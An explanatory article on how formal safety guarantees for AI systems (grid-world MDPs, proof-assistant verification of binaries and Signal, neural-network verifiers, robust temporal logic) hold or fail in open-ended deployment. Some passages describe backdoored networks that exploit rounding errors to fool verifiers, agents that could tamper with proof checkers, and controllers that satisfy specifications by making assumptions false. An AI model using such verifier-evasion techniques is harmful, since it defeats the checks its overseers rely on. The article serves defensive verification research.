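# Which AI alignment guarantees survive the move from bounded games to open-ended deployment

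## What a safety guarantee says and what it takes as fixed

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a proved statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, the system has this property". The property might be that a robot never enters a certain area, or that it does so on at most one trip in a thousand. An assumption is a condition that the proof relies on without proving it. Computer scientists, control engineers and game theorists have proved many such statements, nearly always for bounded games, also called closed environments. In a bounded game, the rules, players, possible states and actions, and end point are fixed and known to whoever writes the proof.

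Open-ended deployment means use in a setting where rules, players or boundaries can change in ways that nobody listed in advance, such as a hospital corridor or the internet. Chess, by contrast, is a bounded game. The US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme on novelty in *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019). In the announcement, the programme manager asked what a chess system would do if, mid-game, the board grew, rooks began to move like bishops, or the aim became to capture all the pawns. We can also ask whether any theorem about the chess system would still hold after such changes.

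### A guarantee on nine cells

Most of the vocabulary fits on a small grid, numbered like a telephone keypad.

| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (start) | 5 (wet floor) | 6 (goal) |
| 7 | 8 (pit) | 9 |

A delivery robot starts in cell 4 and has to reach cell 6. Cell 8 is a pit with no way out. At each step the robot moves one cell north, south, east or west, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. A move from the wet floor of cell 5 goes where the robot aimed with probability 0.98 and slides south into the pit with probability 0.02. All other moves always succeed. The robot loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching cell 6. The trip ends in cell 6 or in the pit.

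This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states (the cells), actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. The short route, 4-5-6, crosses the wet floor and earns 0.98 × 50 − 2 = 47 points on average. The long route, 4-1-2-3-6, avoids the wet floor and earns 50 − 4 = 46, so a robot that only maximises average reward will take the short route. Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best policy in a stated comparison class. The long route has a regret of 1 point per trip when compared with all policies, but none when the class includes only policies that never risk the pit.

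A designer who wants the robot kept out of the pit therefore has to write that separately as a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) works through a similar grid of three cells by two and writes specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its formula $P_{\geq 0.8}[F^{\leq 10}\,\text{goal}]$ means that the robot reaches its goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8. The number of steps a guarantee covers is called its horizon. Verifying a formula means checking that every policy meets it, while synthesis means finding one policy that does. On the nine-cell grid, "stay out of cell 8 for four steps" fails verification because a policy can take the robot from cell 4 to cell 7 and then into the pit. Synthesis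 succeeds because a policy that takes the long route meets the specification. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reports a clear trend towards synthesis in robotics.

The proof for the long route is short. Leave out cells 5 and 8, and in each of the other seven the robot is either at the goal or has a move that certainly lands in one of the seven. It starts in one of them. If it is in one of them at some step and makes such a move, it is still in one of them at the next step. So it is never in cell 8, up to whatever horizon the designer chose. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general version: from a provably safe state there is always a sequence of provably safe actions that keeps the system safe until the horizon, and induction over the steps proves it. (The same check, run while the robot moves,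 is the basis of a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions.)

Every step of that induction uses the same table of transitions, so Krasowski and colleagues require that the transition probabilities stay constant over time and that the model cover everything relevant to safety that the real system can do. Their method does not apply where no such model exists. Safety guarantees in this field normally depend on assumptions of this kind. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, observe that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes how the strength of a guarantee depends on what the designer has to work with. A designer who knows the dynamics, or can simulate them perfectly, can get a firm guarantee for some systems, while one who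 has only recorded data gets a probabilistic guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, include this dependence in their definition of a guarantee, which is a certificate that a system meets a specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.

### For certain, with a probability, on average

Brunke and colleagues write a safety constraint as a number $c_k$ that is zero or less whenever the system is safe at step $k$. The strongest guarantee is that $c_k \leq 0$ at every step up to the horizon. A weaker one is that $\Pr(c_k \leq 0) \geq p$, and a still weaker one limits the expected total, $E[\sum_k c_k] \leq d$. They put this last form in the same class as constraints that have no guarantee and that a designer only encourages by penalizing violations.

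The long route is certain to be safe, while the short route is safe with probability 0.98 per trip. Over fifty trips on the short route, the chance of never falling is $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36. To interpret "98% safe", a reader needs to know the horizon, meaning whether the number applies per step, per trip or per lifetime.

A limit on the average number of failures permits even more kinds of behavior. If a crane lifts the robot out after each fall, the specification might allow one fall per fifty trips on average. The short route meets that limit, but so does a fault that causes no falls in forty-nine batches of fifty trips and then a fall on every trip of the next batch. Such a limit may be tolerable where mistakes are easy to undo. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) makes a similar point about ergodicity, roughly the assumption that an agent can always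 get back to where it was, which would fail here without the crane. The paper says this assumption may be reasonable in games and virtual environments but not in many safety-critical applications.

### Rules, players and boundaries

A bounded game fixes its rules, players and boundaries. The rules are the dynamics and the payoffs. For the players, the game fixes who acts and how they choose. The boundaries determine which states and actions exist, when the game ends, and where the agent and its test environment stop.

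A change in the rules can make a safety guarantee false. If the floor of cell 2 is also wet, with the same 2% slide to the south, the long route is no longer certain to avoid the pit, because the robot can slide from 2 to 5 and, on its next move, from 5 into the pit. The chance of both slides is 0.02 × 0.02, so the robot still avoids the pit with probability 0.9996. If someone digs the pit in cell 2 instead, the long route leads straight into it. A change in payoffs doesn't affect the safety proof as long as the robot keeps its policy, because the proof doesn't use the reward. However, cutting the reward at cell 6 from 50 points to 20 raises the long route's regret from 1 point to 1.6.

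Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a test of this kind, in which a bridge across a lava lake moves by one cell between training and testing. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran the grids again with language models that are no longer the most capable. GPT-5-mini scored close to the maximum on an island it had to cross without touching water, but averaged −34 points on the lava grid with the moved bridge, where about 40 is attainable. In one failed run, it wrongly reasoned that it was level with the gap. Nobody had trained these models on the original bridge, so the low score reflects misread positions more than habits carried over from training, but it does show that success on one grid implies little about success on another.

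Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, lists eleven changes to a grid world after training, mainly to its rules. For example, moves become random, lava becomes harmless, or a door needs a different key. Balloch notes that learning methods commonly assume the training and deployment MDPs are as similar as possible, which cannot be guaranteed in many real settings. All eleven changes keep the number of actions and the shape of the observations constant, and Balloch names changes in other agents' behaviour as a gap in the list.

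Suppose a second player can push the robot one cell south between its moves. If the pushes are random and come at a known rate, they act like another slippery floor, and the prover can add them to the transition probabilities. A player who wants the robot to fall can instead choose when to push. On the short route, one push at cell 5 is certain to put the robot in the pit. On the long route, the worst single push comes in cell 2 and leaves the robot on the wet floor with a 2% chance of falling, while two pushes in a row from cell 2 put it in the pit. If the player also learns from earlier trips, the next cell no longer depends only on the present cell and action, so the nine cells are no longer an MDP and the figure of 0.98 has no meaning.

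Leike and colleagues also have a grid for this, with rooms that each contain two boxes, one of which holds a reward. A friend predicts which box the agent will choose and puts the reward there, so the agent does best to pick one box and stick to it. A foe makes the same prediction but puts the reward in the other box, so an agent that sticks to one box earns almost nothing and has to randomise instead. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example involving autonomous cars. A million miles without intervention from a test driver suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. That estimate may no longer hold for the same cars if human drivers get used to them and start driving more aggressively around them.

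Some designers deal with other agents by weakening the specification. Krasowski and colleagues describe "legal" or "passive" safety, under which unavoidable violations that other agents cause do not count against the system. If another agent pushes the robot into the pit and the robot could not have prevented it, the guarantee still holds.

Changes in boundaries are the easiest to overlook. If a door is opened in the outer wall of cell 3, the robot can enter a corridor that has no row in the transition table, and the proof by induction cannot continue. If the game no longer ends and the robot shuttles all day, a figure proved for one trip has to cover hundreds. The grids used by Leike and colleagues are at most ten cells by ten, with four actions and at most 100 steps, and a deployed agent seldom has limits like these.

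A guarantee may also take the boundary between agent and environment as fixed. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, ordinarily treats the two as strictly separate, with only actions and observations passing between them. Leike and colleagues object that a real agent is a program on a computer, and the computer is part of the environment. In one of their grids, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, which raises its exploration rate to 0.9 and makes most of its later moves random. A guarantee proved for the original policy does not cover the policy the agent follows after drinking.

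### Three verdicts

Each verdict describes how a particular change affects a guarantee. The guarantee *holds* if the change does not affect the property, just as the cut in reward does not affect avoiding the pit. It *weakens gradually* if the property is lost in proportion to the change. For example, when the slide in cell 5 rises from 2% to 3%, the short route's 0.98 falls to 0.97. The guarantee is *void* if the theorem no longer applies to the system, as with the corridor behind cell 3.

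A system may still be safe when its guarantee is void. The corridor may be harmless, but the proof gives no reason to think so. Some broken assumptions also have no effect on safety. Ice in cell 9 changes the rules, but the long route is as safe as before because the robot never enters that cell.

The middle verdict, that a guarantee weakens gradually, is the most demanding because it requires a bound on how far the real transition probabilities have moved. This change is usually measured as a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event (0.01 for the wetter floor), and the error can add up over the steps. Balloch's catalogue has no quantitative measure of the distance between the old MDP and the new one, which Balloch lists as a limitation. Without a bound on that distance, a guarantee that would have weakened gradually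 is in practice void.

### Open-ended systems and open-ended settings

Researchers also call some AI systems open-ended, and that is a different idea. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs or game strategies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error on artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

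$$E[\ell(t,T')] > E[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that an observer who stops learning always has something harder to predict ahead. It is learnable if more history always helps: $E[\ell(t',T)] < E[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t < t' < T$. An open-ended system is both. A television showing static fails on novelty once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, and one that jumps between unrelated channels fails on learnability. The time span counts too. AdA, an agent that learned from a pool of 25 billion task variants in a simulated world, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues class it as finitely open-ended.

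Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) adopt this definition in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, though they note rival ones based on evolution or endless search. They argue that nobody can define in advance what counts as an error for a system whose outputs are new by design, and that tests or guarantees of its alignment go out of date as it evolves. This is hard to dispute for a guarantee that depends on a list of expected outputs, because the list reflects only what the observer who wrote it had learned by then.

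An open-ended system does not invalidate every guarantee. Hughes and colleagues' first example of such a system is AlphaGo, which kept finding strategies new to the best human players on a fixed board under fixed rules. A theorem that covers every policy stays true however inventive the policy becomes. If a solid block fills a pit, for example, no policy can end in the pit. The reverse case deserves more worry than it gets. A robot with a frozen policy is predictable, but it can lose its guarantee if people keep moving the furniture in its building. Whether a guarantee survives depends first on the setting. The system's inventiveness matters only where the proof relied on predicting what the system would do.

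### The order of work

Someone who has to judge a guarantee for a real deployment can take it in four steps, shown here for the long route.

1. List the assumptions. Moves from cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 go where the robot aims; nobody else moves it; no other cell holds a pit; the trip ends at cell 6; the program stays as it was.
2. Test each one against the deployment. Does anyone mop cell 2? Do people share the floor? Dalrymple and colleagues advise taking it for granted that conditions will shift, partly because the use of powerful AI itself creates situations without precedent.
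3. Calculate what remains. With cell 2 wet, it is 0.9996 per trip. With an adaptive pusher who can push twice, it is nothing.
4. Decide what to monitor. For this robot that means moisture in cell 2, any movement the robot did not command, any position reading outside the nine cells, and any change to its software.

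## Finding the assumptions behind a formal proof

The proof for the robot's long route fits in a paragraph, and its assumptions are easy to read off the grid. Proofs about real software can run to millions of lines. People, and now often AI models, write them for a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, where the theorem and the proof are both code. A small trusted program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof, but someone still has to read the theorem and every definition it uses.

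A checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain. The checker can't tell whether those definitions describe the real program, or whether the theorem is what the program's users wanted. Four questions bring out most of what a proof takes for granted:

1. Which property does the theorem state?
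2. Which object has that property: a design, some source code, or one particular compiled program?
3. In which modelled environment does the object run?
4. Which unproved parts does the result trust?

### A proof that 239 programs don't crash

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem published a result to which each question can be applied. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software by running it on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test reaches a library through an entry point, a small program that passes the generated bytes to some of the library's functions. The proofs cover 239 of these entry points.

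According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that for any input under 64 MB the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. This is useful because attackers commonly exploit memory-safety errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, to take over a program. But the property is narrow. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square and then exited normally would satisfy it, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the picture. One part of the project went further. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its format.

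The proof covers machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design. Any compiler error would be in that code, so the common assumption that the compiler translated the source correctly is unnecessary. The theorem also applies only to that exact binary. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat, and wrote fixes. Where a program needed a fix before the proof could succeed, the theorem applies to the repaired version and not to the old release that people may still be running. It also doesn't cover library functions that the entry point never calls.

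The proof assumes that the machine runs one thread with a fixed memory budget and that Linux behaves as its model prescribes. The program is statically linked, meaning it carries its own copy of every library it uses. OpenNET lists threading, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware as risks the project did not formalise.

To accept the result, a reader has to trust Rocq's kernel, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and the formal properties that replace the original fuzz tests. The reader does not have to trust the 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote, because the kernel would reject a wrong step whoever wrote it. No person could review all of those lines, which come to about 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 per instruction.

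The guarantee's coverage of any input under 64 MB is the part that carries over best to open-ended deployment. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs. A fuzzer tests only a tiny fraction of them, and which ones it tests depends on how it generates them. The proof covers them all, so it holds whether a file comes from a colleague or from an AI model that has spent a week looking for a vulnerability. If an AI agent uses one of these programs to open files from the internet, the guarantee still holds when new players appear, provided that they act only through the file.

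A proof about code compiled for one processor does not cover the code compiled for another. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic and Theorem's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically against glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs used a smaller C library, musl. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, the function `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, takes 14 instructions with 4 branches. The version that glibc selects on Leip's x86 processor takes 316 instructions with 45 jumps, so a proof about the musl version gives no reason to believe anything about the glibc version.

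The guarantee therefore does not hold for an x86 server, a 65 MB file, or a library that someone has recompiled with changes. Proofs about code rarely weaken gradually, because there is no useful measure of distance between two binaries. One changed instruction may be harmless or fatal. The theorem has to be proved again for the new binary, but this takes far less work than it used to. Anthropic's work took a few weeks. Leip's project, a collaboration between the security firm Zellic and V12, began in mid-September 2026 and by 30 October had a proof covering complete runs of an x86 program linked with glibc.

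### An attacker inside the theorem

Google DeepMind's proofs for the messaging app Signal are about secrecy, which is harder to state than not crashing. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents verified the app's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions, with more than three million lines of Lean. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives about 6.5 million lines, citing the accompanying paper. Here are the four questions for this result and for Leip's.

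| | Signal program | Leip's x86 program |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Messages stay confidential and authentic against classical attackers, with limits on the damage from a leaked key; the opening handshake also stays secret from a future quantum attacker | Every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way; a crash during start-up is allowed |
| Object | A small command-line program linked with Signal's library, compiled for AArch64 (64-bit ARM); one-to-one messaging only, without key generation | One statically linked 64-bit program |
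| Environment | A model of the processor and of what an attacker can do | Linux on one specific processor; the kernel never refuses memory; nothing outside interferes with the process |
| Trusted parts | Lean's kernel, about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics, assumptions about cryptographic primitives | Lean's kernel, the model of x86 and Linux, the theorem statement |

The Signal theorems cover an adversary who actively tries to read the messages but has only the powers that the model grants. The proofs also assume that the cryptographic primitives, the basic building blocks such as key exchange, are secure. If someone broke one of these primitives, the Lean proofs would remain correct, but the secrecy guarantees that depend on it would no longer hold.

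The DeepMind team sensibly tested its specification by putting two old bugs, both long since fixed, back into test binaries. Machine-checked proofs showed that each violated a security theorem, so the specification rules out at least some programs known to be bad. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, relays a report by *Wired* that the analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the portions of the current code it examined.

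### True theorems about the wrong thing

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents generated about 5,100 theorems for cryptographic code, with 125,000 lines of proof. The paper also compares three models on seven proofs that would each take a person hours, and only Claude Opus 5 completed every one within a single session. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing the specification and the model, where a mistake can pass the kernel's checks.

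One example comes from FaithformBench, a benchmark for AI systems that translate mathematics into formal statements. It includes a deliberately wrong step: if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$, when the correct value is $9 \times 5 = 45$. One system translated this into Lean and declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and an impossible assumption implies anything, so the false claim about 51 becomes a provable theorem. A safety theorem can go wrong in the same way if no real machine could meet its assumptions.

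Formal models of programs can be just as misleading. A benchmark team asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a database that runs on several servers, keeps its copies in agreement. Etcd uses a protocol called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but described little of how Etcd itself works. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored close to 100% on syntax but around 46% on conformance to the code.

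One defence is to translate the program into the proof assistant with a verified or tested automatic translator. Another is to run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Anthropic's project took the second approach with an interpreter that Claude wrote for part of Python. The interpreter had a proof that it follows a formal account of how CPython, the standard implementation, behaves. The project then ran more than 1.7 million generated programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases. The proof alone could not have revealed them, because they are differences between the formal account and CPython itself.

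People can also audit the theorem statement. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code for a long proof in quantum complexity theory. Human experts then read the main theorem and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's primitives, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended hypotheses. This is much less work than reading the proof.

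When an AI agent writes a proof, trusting the result also means trusting whatever keeps the agent away from the checker. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of language models on open conjectures about integer sequences, gave its agents a working Lean installation that they could in principle have tampered with. It therefore took only the proof's source text out of the agent's container, then compiled and checked it elsewhere. The paper lists Lean's kernel, the checking program and the isolation of the containers as the parts that must still be trusted. Even with these precautions, five of the conjectures turned out to have defective formal statements.

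The Ethereum Foundation gives a longer list of assumptions for a result about SP1, a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The list includes the official RISC-V model, the tools that translate code into Lean, and the theorem statements. Without such a list, readers have to work out the assumptions themselves.

### Where verified systems have failed

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that systems with the label can still have bugs. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each with a proof that it coordinates groups of servers correctly. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned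 wrong results.

| Where the bug lay | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Verified protocol code | 0 |
| Interface code between the verified part and the network, disk or operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Chapar's proof, for example, relied on the network never delivering a message twice. Real networks sometimes do, and a duplicate could break the consistency that the proof had established. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing assumptions like this one, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

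Three research prototypes are a small sample, and not all of their bugs have been found. Still, it is impressive that no protocol errors were found, since they are common in unverified systems of this kind. The proofs worked for the code they covered, so a reviewer with a week to examine a verified system would do best to focus on its interfaces.

### Bounding what a neural network can output

A neural network is a program too, but nobody knows how to write "recognises pedestrians" as a formula over pixel values. Verifiers instead prove a weaker property, that the output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated region.

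Suppose a robot has two sensor readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and brakes when its network's output $y$ is above 0.1. The network has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2.$$

In a test with a person in front of the robot, the sensors read (0.6, 0.4). Suppose we want to check that the robot still brakes if each reading changes by at most 0.1. Then $x_1$ lies in [0.5, 0.7] and $x_2$ in [0.3, 0.5]. Their sum is at least 0.8 and their difference at most 0.4, so $h_1 \geq 0.8$, $h_2 \leq 0.4$ and $y \geq 0.4$. These few calculations show that the robot brakes for all of the infinitely many pairs of readings in this region.

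With a margin of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same method gives $h_1 \geq 0.6$ and $h_2 \leq 0.6$, so it shows only that $y \geq 0$. That is too weak to prove braking, although the lowest output in the region is 0.4. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which occurs only at $x_1 = 0.4$, with the highest $h_2$, which occurs only at $x_1 = 0.8$. If we split the region at $x_1 = 0.6$ and repeat the calculation, each half gives $y \geq 0.2$, which proves that the robot brakes in both. Modern verifiers compute tighter bounds, but they also split the hard cases, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

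The classic application is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its lookup table of about two gigabytes into 45 neural networks with 300 hidden neurons each. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks and found counterexamples to others. One property was that, for a given range of distances and speeds, a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

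Because engineers could describe this region in terms of aircraft, the theorem covers every encounter in it, including those unlike anything in testing. But the theorem takes the five quantities as given, so it does not cover a faulty sensor or an aircraft that fails to follow the advice. Covering those failures would require modeling the physical world, which is much harder than modeling a network.

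Verifiers have improved a lot since then. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of benchmarks in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verifiers, and α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. The benchmarks have ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters, and conversations have no obvious equivalent to the box of pixel values that defines which images a proof covers.

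### The network on paper and the network on the chip

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In single precision, a 32-bit number format common in machine learning, $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$. So $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ comes out as 0, while $1 + (10^8 - 10^8)$ comes out as 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce different outputs on two machines.

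An attacker can exploit rounding errors. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use them to hide a backdoor in a network, which a leading verifier missed. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) presents inputs on which a network breaks a robustness claim that a verifier has certified. Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but this does not solve the problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order in which it adds numbers, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier tested in the paper was vulnerable.

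Two of these three attacks rely on a network that someone built to deceive. For an honestly trained network, the guarantee holds in practice if the proved margin is larger than the rounding error. In the smaller region, the braking network's lowest proved output is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.1, so the margin is 0.3. If an engineer can show that rounding on the robot's chip never shifts the output by more than 0.00001, the guarantee for that region also holds on the chip. Without such a bound, the theorem doesn't cover the network as it runs on the robot.

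### From verified regions to the inputs that arrive

Suppose the lights fail in a corridor and the sensors read (0.9, 0.04) with a person ahead. The output is 0.94 − 0.86 = 0.08, and the robot does not brake. The theorem is still true, because this reading lies outside both regions.

Let $R$ be all the verified regions together, and let $D(R)$ be the probability that an input in deployment falls inside them. If the network never fails inside $R$, then

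$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \leq 1 - D(R).$$

The verifier rules out failures inside $R$, but $D(R)$, the share of readings that fall inside $R$, depends on the building, the lighting and the people in it. If that share is 99% in the test building and 60% in the next one, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 40%.

For images, this bound is usually useless. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs between 0 and 1, and a box of ±0.1 around it fills at most $0.2^{784}$, or about $10^{-548}$, of the space of possible images. Volume is a poor guide to probability, since most possible images are noise that no camera would produce. But a new photograph almost never comes within 0.1 of an old one at every pixel, so $D(R)$ stays near zero however many test images the verifier checks.

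Researchers therefore report verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no small change alters the answer. If that share is 90% on 10,000 randomly drawn images, we can expect about 90% on new images. This estimate is a statistical inference that assumes the new images come from the same distribution as the test images. If a hospital buys a different scanner, that assumption fails, even though the proofs about the test images remain valid.

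A runtime monitor could run the verifier on each image as it arrives, but this would show only that the network's answer is stable. A wrong answer, such as mistaking a patient on a stretcher for a laundry trolley, can be just as stable as a correct one.

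## Calculating how much a guarantee weakens when the model is wrong

To classify a guarantee as "weakens gradually", we need a formula that calculates the size of the loss from the size of the modelling error. Such a formula exists for some guarantees, but others fail completely at the first error. The clearest example of complete failure comes from logic.

### One broken assumption

Engineers usually use a formula of the form "assumptions imply guarantee" to specify a system that keeps responding to its environment. In logic, "A implies G" is true whenever A is false, so once the environment breaks an assumption, the formula is true whatever the system does next.

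*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, a controller that stops serving any of them still satisfies its specification. Synthesis tools, which generate a controller from a specification, may produce such a controller, for instance because its circuit is smaller.

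A system can also satisfy its specification by making the specification's assumption false. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a server that must grant every request at the next step, assuming that clients keep sending requests but never repeat one before it is granted. If the server grants nothing, the clients cannot meet both parts of the assumption, so the server satisfies its specification without doing any work.

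Several methods ensure that small violations of an assumption cause only small failures of the guarantee. Under *k*-resilience, the system must meet its guarantee as long as at most *k* violations occur between violation-free periods long enough for it to recover. Another method limits the ratio of steps on which the guarantee fails to steps on which the assumption fails. With a limit of two, if the environment violates the assumption on three steps, the system may violate the guarantee on at most six. Bloem and colleagues object that such methods optimise only for the worst case, so the system may still do less than it could in a friendlier environment.

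Counting requires the designer to choose a measure. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, avoid this by giving the formula "*p* always holds" five truth values instead of two. From best to worst, they are:

1. *p* holds at every step.
2. *p* fails at only finitely many steps.
3. *p* holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often.
4. *p* holds at only finitely many steps.
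5. *p* never holds.

"Always *p* implies always *q*" is fully true only if *q* does at least as well as *p* on this scale. If the assumption *p* fails finitely often, the guarantee *q* may also fail, but only finitely often. When the implication is not fully true, its value is the level that *q* still reaches, so the designer can see how much of the guarantee remains. Checking takes more computation, because the automaton it uses grows roughly as $5^n$ instead of $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of subformulas. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) identifies a fragment of the logic that needs smaller automata, and *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Zimmermann, 2023) extends the approach to systems with probabilities.

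The "finitely many" standard treats one failure and a million alike. It also assumes that the system can recover. Let *p* be "cell 2 is dry" and *q* be "the robot is out of the pit". If cell 2 is wet for a single trip and the robot slides all the way into the pit, it stays there for good, so *q* drops to the fourth level while *p* is still at the second. If a crane could lift the robot out, *q* would stay at the second level. Robust logic therefore offers little beyond the plain implication when harm can't be undone.

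### Adding up small errors

A finer calculation uses probabilities. Let $\eta$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's distribution of the next state and the real one. Then the probability of any event within $H$ steps differs between the model and reality by at most $H\eta$.

To see why, imagine two robots that start in the same cell and follow the same policy, one moving as the model predicts and the other as the real building dictates. Two distributions at distance η overlap in a share $1-\eta$ of their probability. We can therefore draw both robots' next cells together in such a way that they match with probability at least $1-\eta$. After $H$ steps, the robots have never separated with probability at least $(1-\eta)^H$, and in that case a bad event has happened to both or to neither. So

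$$|P_{\text{real}}(\text{bad})-P_{\text{model}}(\text{bad})| \;\leq\; 1-(1-\eta)^H \;\leq\; H\eta.$$

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the middle bound for a wide class of models and shows that no smaller bound is valid in general. Its example needs only a state that stays safe forever in one model but moves to a bad state with probability η at each step in the other. For η = 0.0001, the two bounds are as follows.

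| Steps $H$ | $H\eta$ | $1-(1-\eta)^H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Suppose a proof shows that the bad event never happens in the model. The real system then avoids it over 100 steps with probability at least 0.99. Over 10,000 steps, $H\eta$ reaches 1 and gives no information, because no probability exceeds 1. The exact form still guarantees a 37% chance of avoiding the event, but that is too low to justify deployment.

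The linear form does more damage when the guarantee concerns reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, examine the standard bound on how far a policy's total reward can differ between a model and reality. It assumes a discount factor γ, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as one now. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.999, the most any policy can earn is 1,000. For η = 0.01, the standard bound permits an error of 9,990, about ten times everything there is to lose. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two distributions instead and get

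$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)},$$

which is 909 here. A policy worth 1,000 in the model is thus worth at least 91 in reality. (Their full formula also allows for errors in the reward itself.)

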